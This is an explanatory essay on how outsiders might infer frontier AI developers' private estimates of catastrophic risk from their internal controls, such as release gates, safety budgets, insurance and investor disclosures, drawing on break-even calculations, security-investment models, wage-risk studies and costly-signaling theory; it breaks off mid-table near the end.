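# Inferring What AI Developers Privately Believe About Risk from Their Internal Controls

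## What outsiders can see and what they want to infer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. People who lead such companies have said in public that AI could cause disasters, up to and including human extinction. The companies also act against harm: they test models before release, employ safety researchers, write limits into contracts, buy insurance or go without it, and warn investors. Each of these measures is an *internal control*, meaning any rule, check, post, budget or contract by which a company limits its own risk. (Accountants use the phrase more narrowly, for the procedures that keep a firm's books reliable.)

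Outsiders can see many of these controls and want to infer from them how likely the people in charge really think a given disaster is. How much they can infer depends on what each control costs, what it protects, and why else a company might adopt it.

### Controls and the traces they leave

Internal controls fall into five families.

| Family | What the company decides | What outsiders can see | What usually stays inside |
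|---|---|---|---|
| Release gates | Which checks a model must pass before staff or customers use it | Published frameworks, model reports, late or restricted launches | Full test results, arguments over whether to launch |
| Staffing and budgets | How many people work on safety, with what money and authority | Job advertisements, departures | Spending, computing time, who can veto what |
| Insurance | Which losses to insure and which to carry | Remarks in filings | Policies, premiums, limits |
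| Contract terms | Which uses to forbid, and who pays when something goes wrong | Standard terms of service, lawsuits | Terms negotiated with large customers |
| Investor disclosures | Which dangers to describe to shareholders | Filings with the securities regulator | Drafts and legal advice |

Developers describe their release gates in safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Investor disclosures belong on the list because describing a danger in a prospectus weakens the legal claims of shareholders who later lose money over it.

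Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but the law now requires it in some places. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, these large developers must publish a framework covering their capability thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, lists New York and Illinois as the other states with such laws. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier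 AI Models* (2026).

The public sees only part of what the companies write down. California lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. In the European Union, developers who follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office and publish a summarized version "as necessary", in the words of LexBlog. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, objects that the published material is mainly the developers' own account of themselves. None of these California rules requires a company to publish a probability. Readers of a framework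 can learn at what level of capability the safeguards tighten, but must guess how likely the company thinks those safeguards are to fail.

Employees can reveal some of what outsiders cannot see. The California law forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic risks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

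Some of the most revealing information becomes public through disputes. The terms of use that a company negotiates with a military customer would normally stay private. But Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump said in February 2026 he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and that Anthropic's prospectus now discusses the dispute.

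Former staff also describe what happened inside the companies. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, showed executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race between AI laboratories. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept going back to how to raise more money (quoted in Alexander's 2026 essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). This is one participant's memory of a colleague's reaction, years after the event, but it is still closer to a private belief than most of what a framework contains.

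Outsiders can also ask developers directly. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. Five of the developers returned the questionnaire.

### Whose belief, which harm, what period

A *private risk estimate* is the probability that a company's decision-makers actually assign to a particular harm. A *stated estimate* is the number or warning they give publicly. Neither means much unless we specify whose belief it is, which harm it concerns and what period it covers.

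A company's chief executive, board and safety staff may estimate the risk quite differently, and a control reflects the view of whoever makes the final decision on it. At OpenAI, leadership can override the internal Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. A launch there may therefore reveal more about the executives' estimate than about the safety staff's. The safety staff may not be the most worried. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Newport, quotes a September 2026 post in which Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks was giving an impression of colleagues, which is weaker evidence than a staff survey.

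A belief about risk may concern a lawsuit, a cyberattack, a mass-casualty event or human extinction. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An executive could think such an incident quite likely and extinction very unlikely. Beliefs also depend on the period they cover, which people often leave out, as the campaign group PauseAI cautions in its collection of public estimates, *List of p(doom) values*.

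Suppose a journalist asks two directors of the same developer whether AI is risky, and one says yes and the other says no. The journalist then asks each for her probabilities over the next ten years, and both give the same figures (invented here): 90% for a costly lawsuit, 5% for a mass-casualty event, and 0.5% for human extinction. The directors agree about these risks. They answered the first question differently because the one who said yes was thinking of the lawsuit and the other was thinking of extinction.

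Real estimates change in the same way when the harm is defined differently. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues AI could cause extinction. The ten years start when AI becomes powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, so converting either figure into a probability for a calendar year requires guessing when that will happen.

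### Public numbers and the argument of September 2026

AI researchers call such figures p(doom), for "probability of doom". Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The table lists figures from people in senior posts at AI developers and from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023. Evan Hubinger's figure comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

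| Person | Figure | Harm | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | Not stated | Scribner |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next decade | Axios |
| Jan Leike, alignment researcher at Anthropic (2023) | 10% to 90% | "Doom", undefined | Not stated | If Anyone Builds It |
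| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind (2011) | 5% to 50% | Extinction or worse, from badly made AI | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Not stated | Axios |

Hubinger's figure is the only one in the table that combines a known holder, a definite harm and a period that starts now. Amodei's range is the one people quote most loosely. Scribner attaches it to a catastrophic outcome, while Nolan describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's own words were vaguer than either. When asked for a p(doom) at a public event in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two numbers add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling future,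 which suggests he was roughly dividing up the possibilities more than calculating.

These numbers had been familiar inside the field for years, but they reached a mass audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that many executives soften their phrasing in the press and "express fear privately" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If that is right, stated estimates are lower than private ones. Hubinger backed Coxon the same day, gave the figure in the table, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's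 human extinction warning*, 2026), but gave no number.

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the head of a safety team gives a probability of extinction from AI, it sounds like an expert's measurement, although nobody has ever observed such an extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton concedes much of this. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". This objection concerns the forecast's accuracy. Outsiders want to learn what the person giving it believes, and even a worthless forecast can be an honest report of that.

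### The same conduct, read two ways

Compared with these statements, the companies' conduct is mixed. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if danger approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" in parts of the industry, referring to reassuring messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that do not match their commercial conduct and lobbying. The reviewers were grading practices, and a company may fall short of its promises whatever its leaders believe about the danger.

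Outsiders can also see what individual employees do. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes his alarm more credible, but it is little evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe.

Some observers take continued development as proof that the warnings are insincere, because people who really expected a one-in-four chance of disaster would stop. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* remarks that Amodei seems unconcerned by his own figure. Others see the warnings as a bid for rules that would shut out smaller rivals, or as marketing, since Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

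Alexander answers that the warnings are sincere, noting that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This makes it hard to believe that anyone invented the worry for a share sale, but it doesn't show how high Amodei's estimate of the risk is today. Newport also thinks the warnings are sincere, and for that reason finds the decision to keep building indefensible. Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone with that attitude could think the risk is high and keep building, so this motive and others have to be ruled out before continued work can be treated as a sign of disbelief.

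When people's words and actions seem to disagree, economists can use *revealed preference*, which means inferring what someone values or believes from choices that require them to give something up. A cyclist might tell her friends that her street is perfectly safe, then spend $150 on a lock when the shop also had one for $20. The purchase is evidence that she thinks theft is more likely than she admits, but it is hard to tell how much more likely without knowing what the bicycle is worth to her. She might also have bought the lock because her insurer requires that model, in which case the purchase reflects the insurer's opinion and is very little evidence of her own.

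An outsider can try to infer a developer's beliefs about risk from its safeguards, much as a passer-by might look at a bicycle lock and infer how likely the owner thinks theft is. If the outsider has good figures for the cost of a precaution and the loss it prevents, they can calculate the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the expense. But while a cyclist bears the whole loss of her bicycle, most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, and a company budgeting for its own protection may not count that damage.

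Forecasters, regulators, insurers and investors all have practical reasons to attempt the inference. Developers see their models' abilities months before the public does, so an honest internal estimate would give forecasters information that no outside expert has. A developer's belief can matter legally to regulators because California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Insurers have to set a price for a customer who knows the product far better than they do. Anthropic told investors that "no single insurer" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not. Its prospectus of about 300 pages spends some 94 on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors have to work out which of these warnings the company's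 managers take seriously and which were included as a legal precaution.

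## Turning a precaution into a probability

A company that weighs costs and benefits takes a precaution when the price is no higher than the loss it expects to avoid. Let C be the cost of the precaution and L the *private loss*, meaning the part of the harm that the company itself would bear. Let Δp be the amount by which the company thinks the precaution cuts the probability of that loss. The company adopts the precaution if

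C ≤ Δp × L

Dividing both sides by L gives Δp ≥ C/L. The ratio C/L is the *break-even probability*, the smallest reduction in risk that makes the precaution worth its cost to the company. An outsider can conclude that the company expects a reduction of at least C/L if it adopts the precaution, and a smaller one if it refuses.

Suppose a developer postpones a launch to run more safety tests. The delay costs $200 million, and the developer thinks the tests will halve the chance of an accident that would cost it $20 billion. To break even, the tests must lower that chance by at least $200 million divided by $20 billion, or one percentage point. Since the developer expects the tests to halve the chance, it must have put the original chance at 2% or more.

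This is only a floor, because a developer who put the chance at 10% or 50% would also have accepted the delay. To find a ceiling, we need a precaution the developer rejected. Suppose it could have waited longer, at a total cost of $1 billion, and cut the risk by three quarters instead of half. The extra wait would have cost $800 million and removed another quarter of the original risk. If the developer refused, a quarter of its estimate multiplied by $20 billion must have been less than $800 million, so its estimate was below 16%. The two choices together place the estimate between 2% and 16%, and knowing what other delays the developer considered could narrow the range further. Outsiders can usually infer only a floor, because companies seldom announce the precautions they reject.

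### Belief and stakes

The range of 2% to 16% depends on the $20 billion loss, which an outsider would normally have to guess. The table repeats the calculation for the same two choices with other losses.

| Private loss from the accident | Lowest estimate consistent with the short delay | Highest estimate consistent with refusing the long one |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 8% | 64% |
| $20 billion | 2% | 16% |
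| $900 billion | 0.04% | 0.36% |

In every row, the probability multiplied by the loss lies between $400 million and $3.2 billion. The developer's choices reveal only this expected loss, not the probability or the stakes separately. A worried company with little to lose would accept the short delay and refuse the long one, as would a calm company with a great deal to lose. This is the *identification problem*, in which the same choice fits many combinations of belief, stakes and motive, so an observer cannot tell from the choice alone which combination produced it.

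A change in a developer's probability estimate is easier to infer than the estimate itself. If the developer accepts a long delay for its next model after rejecting one for its last, and the costs and stakes have stayed the same, then its estimate has risen, even if we don't know how large the potential loss is. But if the company has tripled in value since the last launch, it may have accepted the delay because it has more to lose.

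Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, showed the same difficulty in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer would offer, combining two preferences (caring only about their own money or equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about how likely the other player was to accept a given offer. Four of the six types offered exactly half. Two of those four were selfish and offered half because they expected a lower offer to be refused too often.

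Economists usually get around this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, so only their preferences are left to work out. Manski considers this assumption "hopelessly optimistic" in general, since ordinary people would have to solve inference problems that professional economists still argue about. It helps even less with AI catastrophes, because nobody knows the correct probability.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with their choices. Economists have done this in surveys about job loss, future income and crime. People surveyed about job loss have little reason to distort their answers, but the head of an AI company has to think about investors, regulators and lawyers. Still, outsiders can check a stated estimate against the developer's choices. Suppose a developer says the chance of an accident is 10%, then refuses a $200 million delay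 that it agrees would halve that chance. If it believes its estimate, it values a reduction of five percentage points at less than $200 million, which implies that it expects to lose less than $4 billion if the accident happens. An outsider who is sure the accident would cost the company more than that has reason to doubt the 10%.

### How much of the harm the company counts

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an accident does $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $900 billion loses $900 billion and other people bear the rest. A company that acts only for its shareholders would therefore spend no more to prevent that accident than to prevent one just large enough to bankrupt it. This means we can't tell from its precautions whether it is worried about a ruinous lawsuit or about human extinction.

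The cap also weakens the argument that people who really expected a one-in-four chance of disaster would stop building AI. Suppose stopping would cost this company $500 billion of its value and remove the risk entirely. The break-even probability is $500 billion divided by $900 billion, or about 56%. A company that cared only about its shareholders would keep building at 25%, so its decision to continue isn't evidence that its estimate is lower.

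If executives also care about their own lives and other people's, L is much larger than the value of the company, and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify stopping. Executives who carry on anyway probably believe that Δp is small, meaning that stopping would reduce the risk only slightly. They could believe this even if they think disaster is likely, for example because they expect a rival to build the same system a few months later.

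Greater concern for the public also makes a company's precautions less informative about how likely it thinks disaster is. If the executives in the first example counted $10 trillion of harm to the public, they would accept the $200 million delay at any estimate above 0.004%.

### Whether the company thinks the precaution works

In the examples so far, the outsider knew that the developer expected the tests to halve the risk. Real outsiders also have to guess how much risk the developer expected the tests to remove. If the developer expected them to remove only a tenth, then paying $200 million for them would imply an estimate of at least 10%, five times the original floor. A refusal is even harder to interpret, because the developer may think either that the danger is small or that the precaution is useless.

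Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include this belief in a model of competing AI developers. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning the race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms all of them. The odds that a developer does not cause a disaster are

s = A × X^α × P^(−θ)

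where X is the computing power spent on safety and P is the performance of the system. The exponent α sets how quickly safety improves with spending, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A is the productivity of safety work. A developer who believes that A is low thinks safety is expensive and that it takes more investment to reach a given level. Jensen and colleagues call this developer "safety-conscious". In an appendix they consider a developer who is safety-conscious in another sense, because it believes a disaster would cost it more.

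In the model, this difference affects which developer it is better to help. When only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and developers disagree strongly enough about A, giving cheaper computing to the one who thinks safety is expensive makes the race safer than giving it to its rival. When they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried one, because the more worried one gives up less safety under pressure. These patterns come from solving the model numerically for many settings and are not proven theorems.

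A larger safety budget does not necessarily mean that a developer is more afraid of disaster. A simplified version of the model, with one developer and no rivals, shows why. With α set to 1 and θ set to 0, the odds of safety are A times spending. Suppose a disaster would cost the developer $10 billion. An optimistic developer thinks $100 million of safety work would buy even odds of avoiding disaster, while a pessimistic one thinks even odds would cost $8.1 billion. If each minimizes the sum of its spending and its expected loss, both spend $900 million. At that level of spending, the optimist expects a 10% chance of disaster and the pessimist expects a 90% chance.

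The optimist and the pessimist both stop at $900 million, the optimist because it sees little risk left to remove and the pessimist because it expects further spending to remove too little risk to justify the cost. The developer with the largest budget, $2.5 billion, holds views between these two and expects a 50% chance of disaster after spending it. A developer who thought that reducing the chance of disaster to 50% would cost more than $10 billion would spend nothing.

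### Attitude to risk

The break-even formula also assumes the company is *risk-neutral*, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. A risk-neutral company is indifferent between paying $200 million for certain and facing a 1% chance of losing $20 billion. Most owners would rather pay the $200 million, particularly if $20 billion is most of what they have.

Suppose the developer in the first example is worth $25 billion, and its owners dislike every halving of that value equally, a common assumption about cautious investors. They would accept the $200 million delay at an estimate of about 1%, where risk-neutral owners would need 2%. An outsider who ignored their caution would overstate their estimate by a factor of two. An outsider could also understate the estimate of executives who would share in the gains from a gamble but not in the losses, because they might refuse the delay even if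 they thought an accident was quite likely.

### From a safety budget to an expected loss

A company can usually set a budget at any level it likes, and the exact amount it chooses carries more information than a yes or no. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. In their model, an attack on unprotected data succeeds with probability v. They multiply this by L, which here stands for the loss from a successful attack times the chance that someone attacks, to get the expected loss vL. Spending an amount z on security lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company chooses z to maximize

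[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

which means that it keeps spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb then had to specify how quickly security spending reduces the risk. They tried two families of curves, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz+1), where α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both families, the best budget is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and it is often much less. When β is 1 in the first family, it is never more than 25% of the expected loss.

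The rule also lets an outsider infer a company's expected loss from its spending. If a company spends $100 million on security and follows the model, its expected loss without that spending must be at least 2.718 times as much, or about $272 million. The ordinary break-even formula would imply only that the expected loss was at least $100 million. Dividing the minimum expected loss by the size of the possible loss gives a minimum probability, which is about 1.4% for a private loss of $20 billion and about 0.03% for one of $900 billion.

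The rule sets no upper limit on the company's estimate of its risk. In the second family of curves, highly vulnerable data are so expensive to protect that the company does best to spend nothing on them. In one of the paper's examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, security is worth buying only if the vulnerability, v, is between about 10% and 70%. A company with no security budget may therefore believe that its data are nearly safe or that they are too vulnerable to be worth protecting.

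The 37% limit also depends on the curves. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every curve that met their general conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it does not, by constructing curves that meet all the conditions but justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition allowed spending close to 100%. At those limits, a $100 million budget implies an expected loss of only $200 million or $100 million. Willemson's curves are based on the idea that enough money can remove a threat completely. Some AI precautions do this. For example, a cancelled model can't cause an accident, so the 37% rule shouldn't be applied to cancellations.

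Fixed costs can also break the rule, because a company that must pay for a whole new security team before it gets any benefit may reasonably spend a larger share of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses, for which they consider risk neutrality unrealistic. A cautious company spends more against a given danger, so applying their rule to its budget would overstate its estimate of that danger. An outsider could reasonably try the rule on what a developer spends to stop thieves from copying its models, but not on what it spends to prevent mass-casualty accidents or extinction.

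### Wages for dangerous work

Economists have used the equation C = Δp × L for decades, but they usually know the risk and solve for the value. Their main evidence is the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $700 a year, 10,000 of them together receive $7 million for one expected death. Economists call this figure the *value of a statistical life*.

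Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, reviewed more than 60 studies of such premiums from ten countries. The studies typically compare wages across jobs with different death rates, controlling for education, experience and type of work. Most of the US studies put the value of a statistical life between $4 million and $9 million. Nearly all the researchers used official death rates, although ideally they would have used the risks that workers and employers believe they face. Very few had asked workers, and Viscusi and Aldy found no research on what firms believed.

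Bad risk figures can distort the results. Several early studies used insurance data that counted all deaths among people in an occupation, whether or not the job had caused them. As a result, the data listed acting as one of the most dangerous professions. Later data are much better. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, cite a survey in which chemical workers' estimates of their own risk matched the industry's recorded injury rate.

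Even with good data, estimates vary widely. Among the preferred estimates from studies using the US government's census of workplace deaths, Kniesner and Viscusi report a 5th percentile of $3.3 million and a 95th percentile of $33.1 million. Part of that tenfold range reflects real differences between workers, such as income. But *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti 2023) describes "persistent credibility challenges" in the whole line of research, and *Risk without reward* (Dorman and Boden 2023) calls the idea that wages compensate workers for danger a myth. An outsider studying an AI developer has weaker data, with few companies to compare and no death rates to use in place of the companies' beliefs about risk.

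The wage studies do give a figure for L if executives care about everyone. At $10 million per life, close to the median US estimate, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Executives who weighed lives this way would give up $500 billion to cut the chance of extinction by about six in a million. Executives who refuse must either think that stopping would reduce the risk by less than that, think that AI's benefits to the world would outweigh the reduction, or not weigh lives this way.

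### Pesticide bans

Cropper, Evans and colleagues studied a case in which the decision-makers had published their risk estimates, in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (1992). Between 1975 and 1989, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed 19 pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals and were in use on food crops. It decided separately for each crop, which gave the researchers 245 decisions, 96 of them bans. For each decision, they collected the EPA's figures for cancer risk and for growers' losses in the first year after a ban, where available, and recorded which interest groups had commented. Then they estimated how each factor changed the probability of a ban.

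Higher risks made a ban more likely and higher losses to growers made it less likely, so the EPA was balancing the two. The researchers could then calculate how much loss to growers the agency would accept to prevent one case of cancer. The figure was about $35 million for workers who apply pesticides and about $60,000, nearly 600 times less, for consumers who eat traces of pesticide in food. Both figures are rough, and the consumer figure rests on an effect that was statistically significant in only one of the three main versions of the analysis.

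Cropper and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap, one about officials' values and one about their beliefs. Officials may have cared more about a small group of identifiable workers, each facing a fairly high risk. Or they may have distrusted the estimates for food, which assumed that farmers used the pesticide on every acre and left the maximum legal residue. If officials had valued every cancer case equally, they must have thought the food estimates were almost 600 times too high relative to the others, which suggests that distrust doesn't explain the whole gap. But we can't tell from the decisions alone how much each explanation contributed, even though there were 245 of them and the official risk figures were published. There is less evidence about an AI developer, which makes only a handful of major launch decisions a year and keeps most of its figures secret.

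### Executives' stock options

The closest precedent for inferring private beliefs comes from corporate finance. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) used stock option records from 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994 to identify chief executives who were too optimistic about their own companies. These options give an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Executives can't sell the options or bet against their company's shares, and their careers already depend on the company, so a cautious executive should use the options and sell the shares once the price has risen far enough. One who keeps waiting presumably expects the price to rise further.

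The researchers had to decide how long an executive could keep a stock option before it counted as a sign of overconfidence. For one measure, they assumed a particular level of caution and that executives had about two thirds of their wealth in company stock. On those assumptions, an executive should use at least some of an option by its fifth year if the share price is 67% above the option's fixed price. The researchers classified executives as overconfident if they failed to do this at least twice. If executives have half of their wealth in company stock instead, the threshold rises to 100%. A second measure identified executives who kept an option until its final year, and a third identified those who regularly bought more of their company's shares. By the three measures, 58 of 113, 85 of 661 and 97 of 158 executives counted as overconfident.

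Malmendier and Tate then tested other explanations for why executives held their options. Executives with good inside information should have made money by waiting, but those who waited past the 67% threshold beat the S&P 500 only about 46% of the time. Delaying taxes could explain why someone keeps an option but not why they buy more shares. They also predicted that overconfident executives, who think the market undervalues their shares, would avoid issuing new ones and invest heavily only when the company had cash. The data confirmed this. A greater appetite for risk should have had the opposite effect, since bolder executives would be more willing to borrow.

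This second test makes the study more convincing than an inference from options alone. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be another decision that a high risk estimate would explain but the rival explanations would not.

Later work broadly supports the measure but shows that it is noisy. In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), Malmendier and Tate calculated the final-year measure from two databases that should have given identical results, and found a correlation of only 0.56. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (2020), Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina compared the measure with consultants' assessments of 67 people who later ran public companies. The nine labeled overconfident scored lower on listening and openness to criticism, among other traits, which fits the label. But the group is small, and the consultants had not rated overconfidence itself.

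Even with detailed records on hundreds of executives, Malmendier and Tate sorted them into only two groups and did not try to measure how overconfident each one was. Their method also can't detect a fear of extinction. An executive who expected AI to kill everyone would have little financial reason to sell shares, because the money would be worthless if they were right.

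## Ruling out other reasons for the same precaution

In the break-even formula, a company pays for a precaution only to lower its risk. Real companies also take precautions to obey the law, please customers, attract staff or look responsible. A *rival explanation* is any reason for adopting a control other than a high private risk estimate. Each one gives a company that isn't worried about the risk more reason to adopt the control.

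### When a control separates worried companies from calm ones

A *costly signal* is an action that is informative because a company with different beliefs would find it too expensive to copy. With C as the control's cost and L as the private loss, as before, suppose the control removes a share e of a risk that the company puts at p. The company then expects the control to save it e × p × L. Let R be the value of the reputation that the control earns. The company adopts the control if

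R ≥ C − e × p × L

The right-hand side is the control's net cost. It is lower for a worried company, which expects avoided harm to offset more of what it spends.

In a hypothetical example, the control costs $100 million and e × L is $5 billion. A worried company that puts the risk at 2% expects to save $100 million, so its net cost is zero. A calm company that puts the risk at 0.1% expects to save $5 million, so its net cost is $95 million. Rearranging the formula to p ≥ (C − R)/(e × L) gives the lowest risk estimate that would justify the control.

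| Reputation earned | Worried company (2%) | Calm company (0.1%) | Lowest estimate that justifies the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adopts, just breaking even | Refuses | 2% |
| $50 million | Adopts | Refuses | 1% |
| $120 million | Adopts | Adopts | None |

At $120 million both companies adopt, and the control reveals nothing about what either believes.

R can be any benefit besides lower risk, such as avoiding a fine or winning a contract. An outsider who overlooks a $50 million benefit will set the floor at 2% when it should be 1%. Finding such a benefit lowers the floor, but it doesn't show that the company isn't worried, because a company that would be fined for skipping a safety test may also be very afraid of an accident.

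The bottom row assumes a fixed reward of $120 million, which would be right if customers paid for the control itself. If they pay because adoption suggests that a company is worried, the reward shrinks as more calm companies adopt. Suppose half of all companies are worried, and the reward is $120 million multiplied by the probability that an adopter is worried. The reward would be $60 million if every company adopted, which is too little for calm companies, and $120 million if only worried companies did, which is enough for calm ones to adopt too. It settles at $95 million, with about a quarter of the calm companies adopting. An adopter is then worried with a probability of 79%, so the control is still evidence of worry, though weaker than before.

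*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this kind of theory to AI companies and raises two practical problems. First, companies can send undemanding signals without changing how they behave, while demanding ones may be incompatible with staying competitive. Second, once companies know which signals are rewarded, they have a reason to send them without doing what the signals are supposed to indicate.

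### Observations that expose a rival explanation

Each rival explanation predicts when a control should appear, whom it should cover and when the company should drop it.

| Rival explanation | What would expose it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The control starts when the law does and meets only the minimum | It began earlier or goes further |
| Government order | The company lifts it when the order ends | It continues afterwards |
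| Position in the race | It disappears when a rival catches up | It survives the loss of a lead |
| Publicity | The company announces it but neglects the parts nobody can see | It came to light through a leak or a lawsuit |
| Recruitment | The company advertises it to applicants and relaxes it when hiring slows | It covers matters that applicants never see |
| Customer demand | It covers only the harms that customers ask about | The company keeps it after losing customers over it |
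| Scarce computing capacity | It ends when new data centers open, and harmless models of the same size face the same limits | The company has capacity to spare |
| Imitation | It follows a rival's version closely in time and wording | The company moved first |

One decision can fit several rows at once. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, it gave selected technology partners access instead, so that defenders could prepare. Fear of cyberattacks would explain this decision, but so would a wish for publicity or a shortage of computing capacity, since a few partners use less capacity than the public would. An outsider could learn more by watching whether the limits outlasted any shortage, but only if nobody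 else was setting them. The US government's changes of position on Mythos, described in Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), make that test harder.

A control that a developer drops when rivals catch up is also hard to interpret. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports the view of the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She may be right, but a developer could also weaken a pledge because it thinks its own restraint removes less risk once others have similar models, in which case e has fallen but p has not.

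Even a clearly expensive choice may have a political motive. Anthropic says it refuses to sell to companies controlled by China, "forgoing significant short-term revenue". This cost counts against customer demand as the explanation. But Anthropic announced the refusal in a statement that also praised the position of two US senators, so winning goodwill in Washington is plausibly part of the motive. The stated purpose is to deny AI to China's military and intelligence services, so the refusal is weak evidence about the chance of an accident at Anthropic.

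If four developers copy a fifth company's safety framework, outsiders learn little more about what developers believe about risk from all five documents than from the original alone.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists who study how governments make threats and promises believable used to recognize two methods, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI, and the examples in the table are CSET's.

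| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever happens later | Building large facilities for testing models |
| Reducible costs | Now, but later conduct can offset the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centers |
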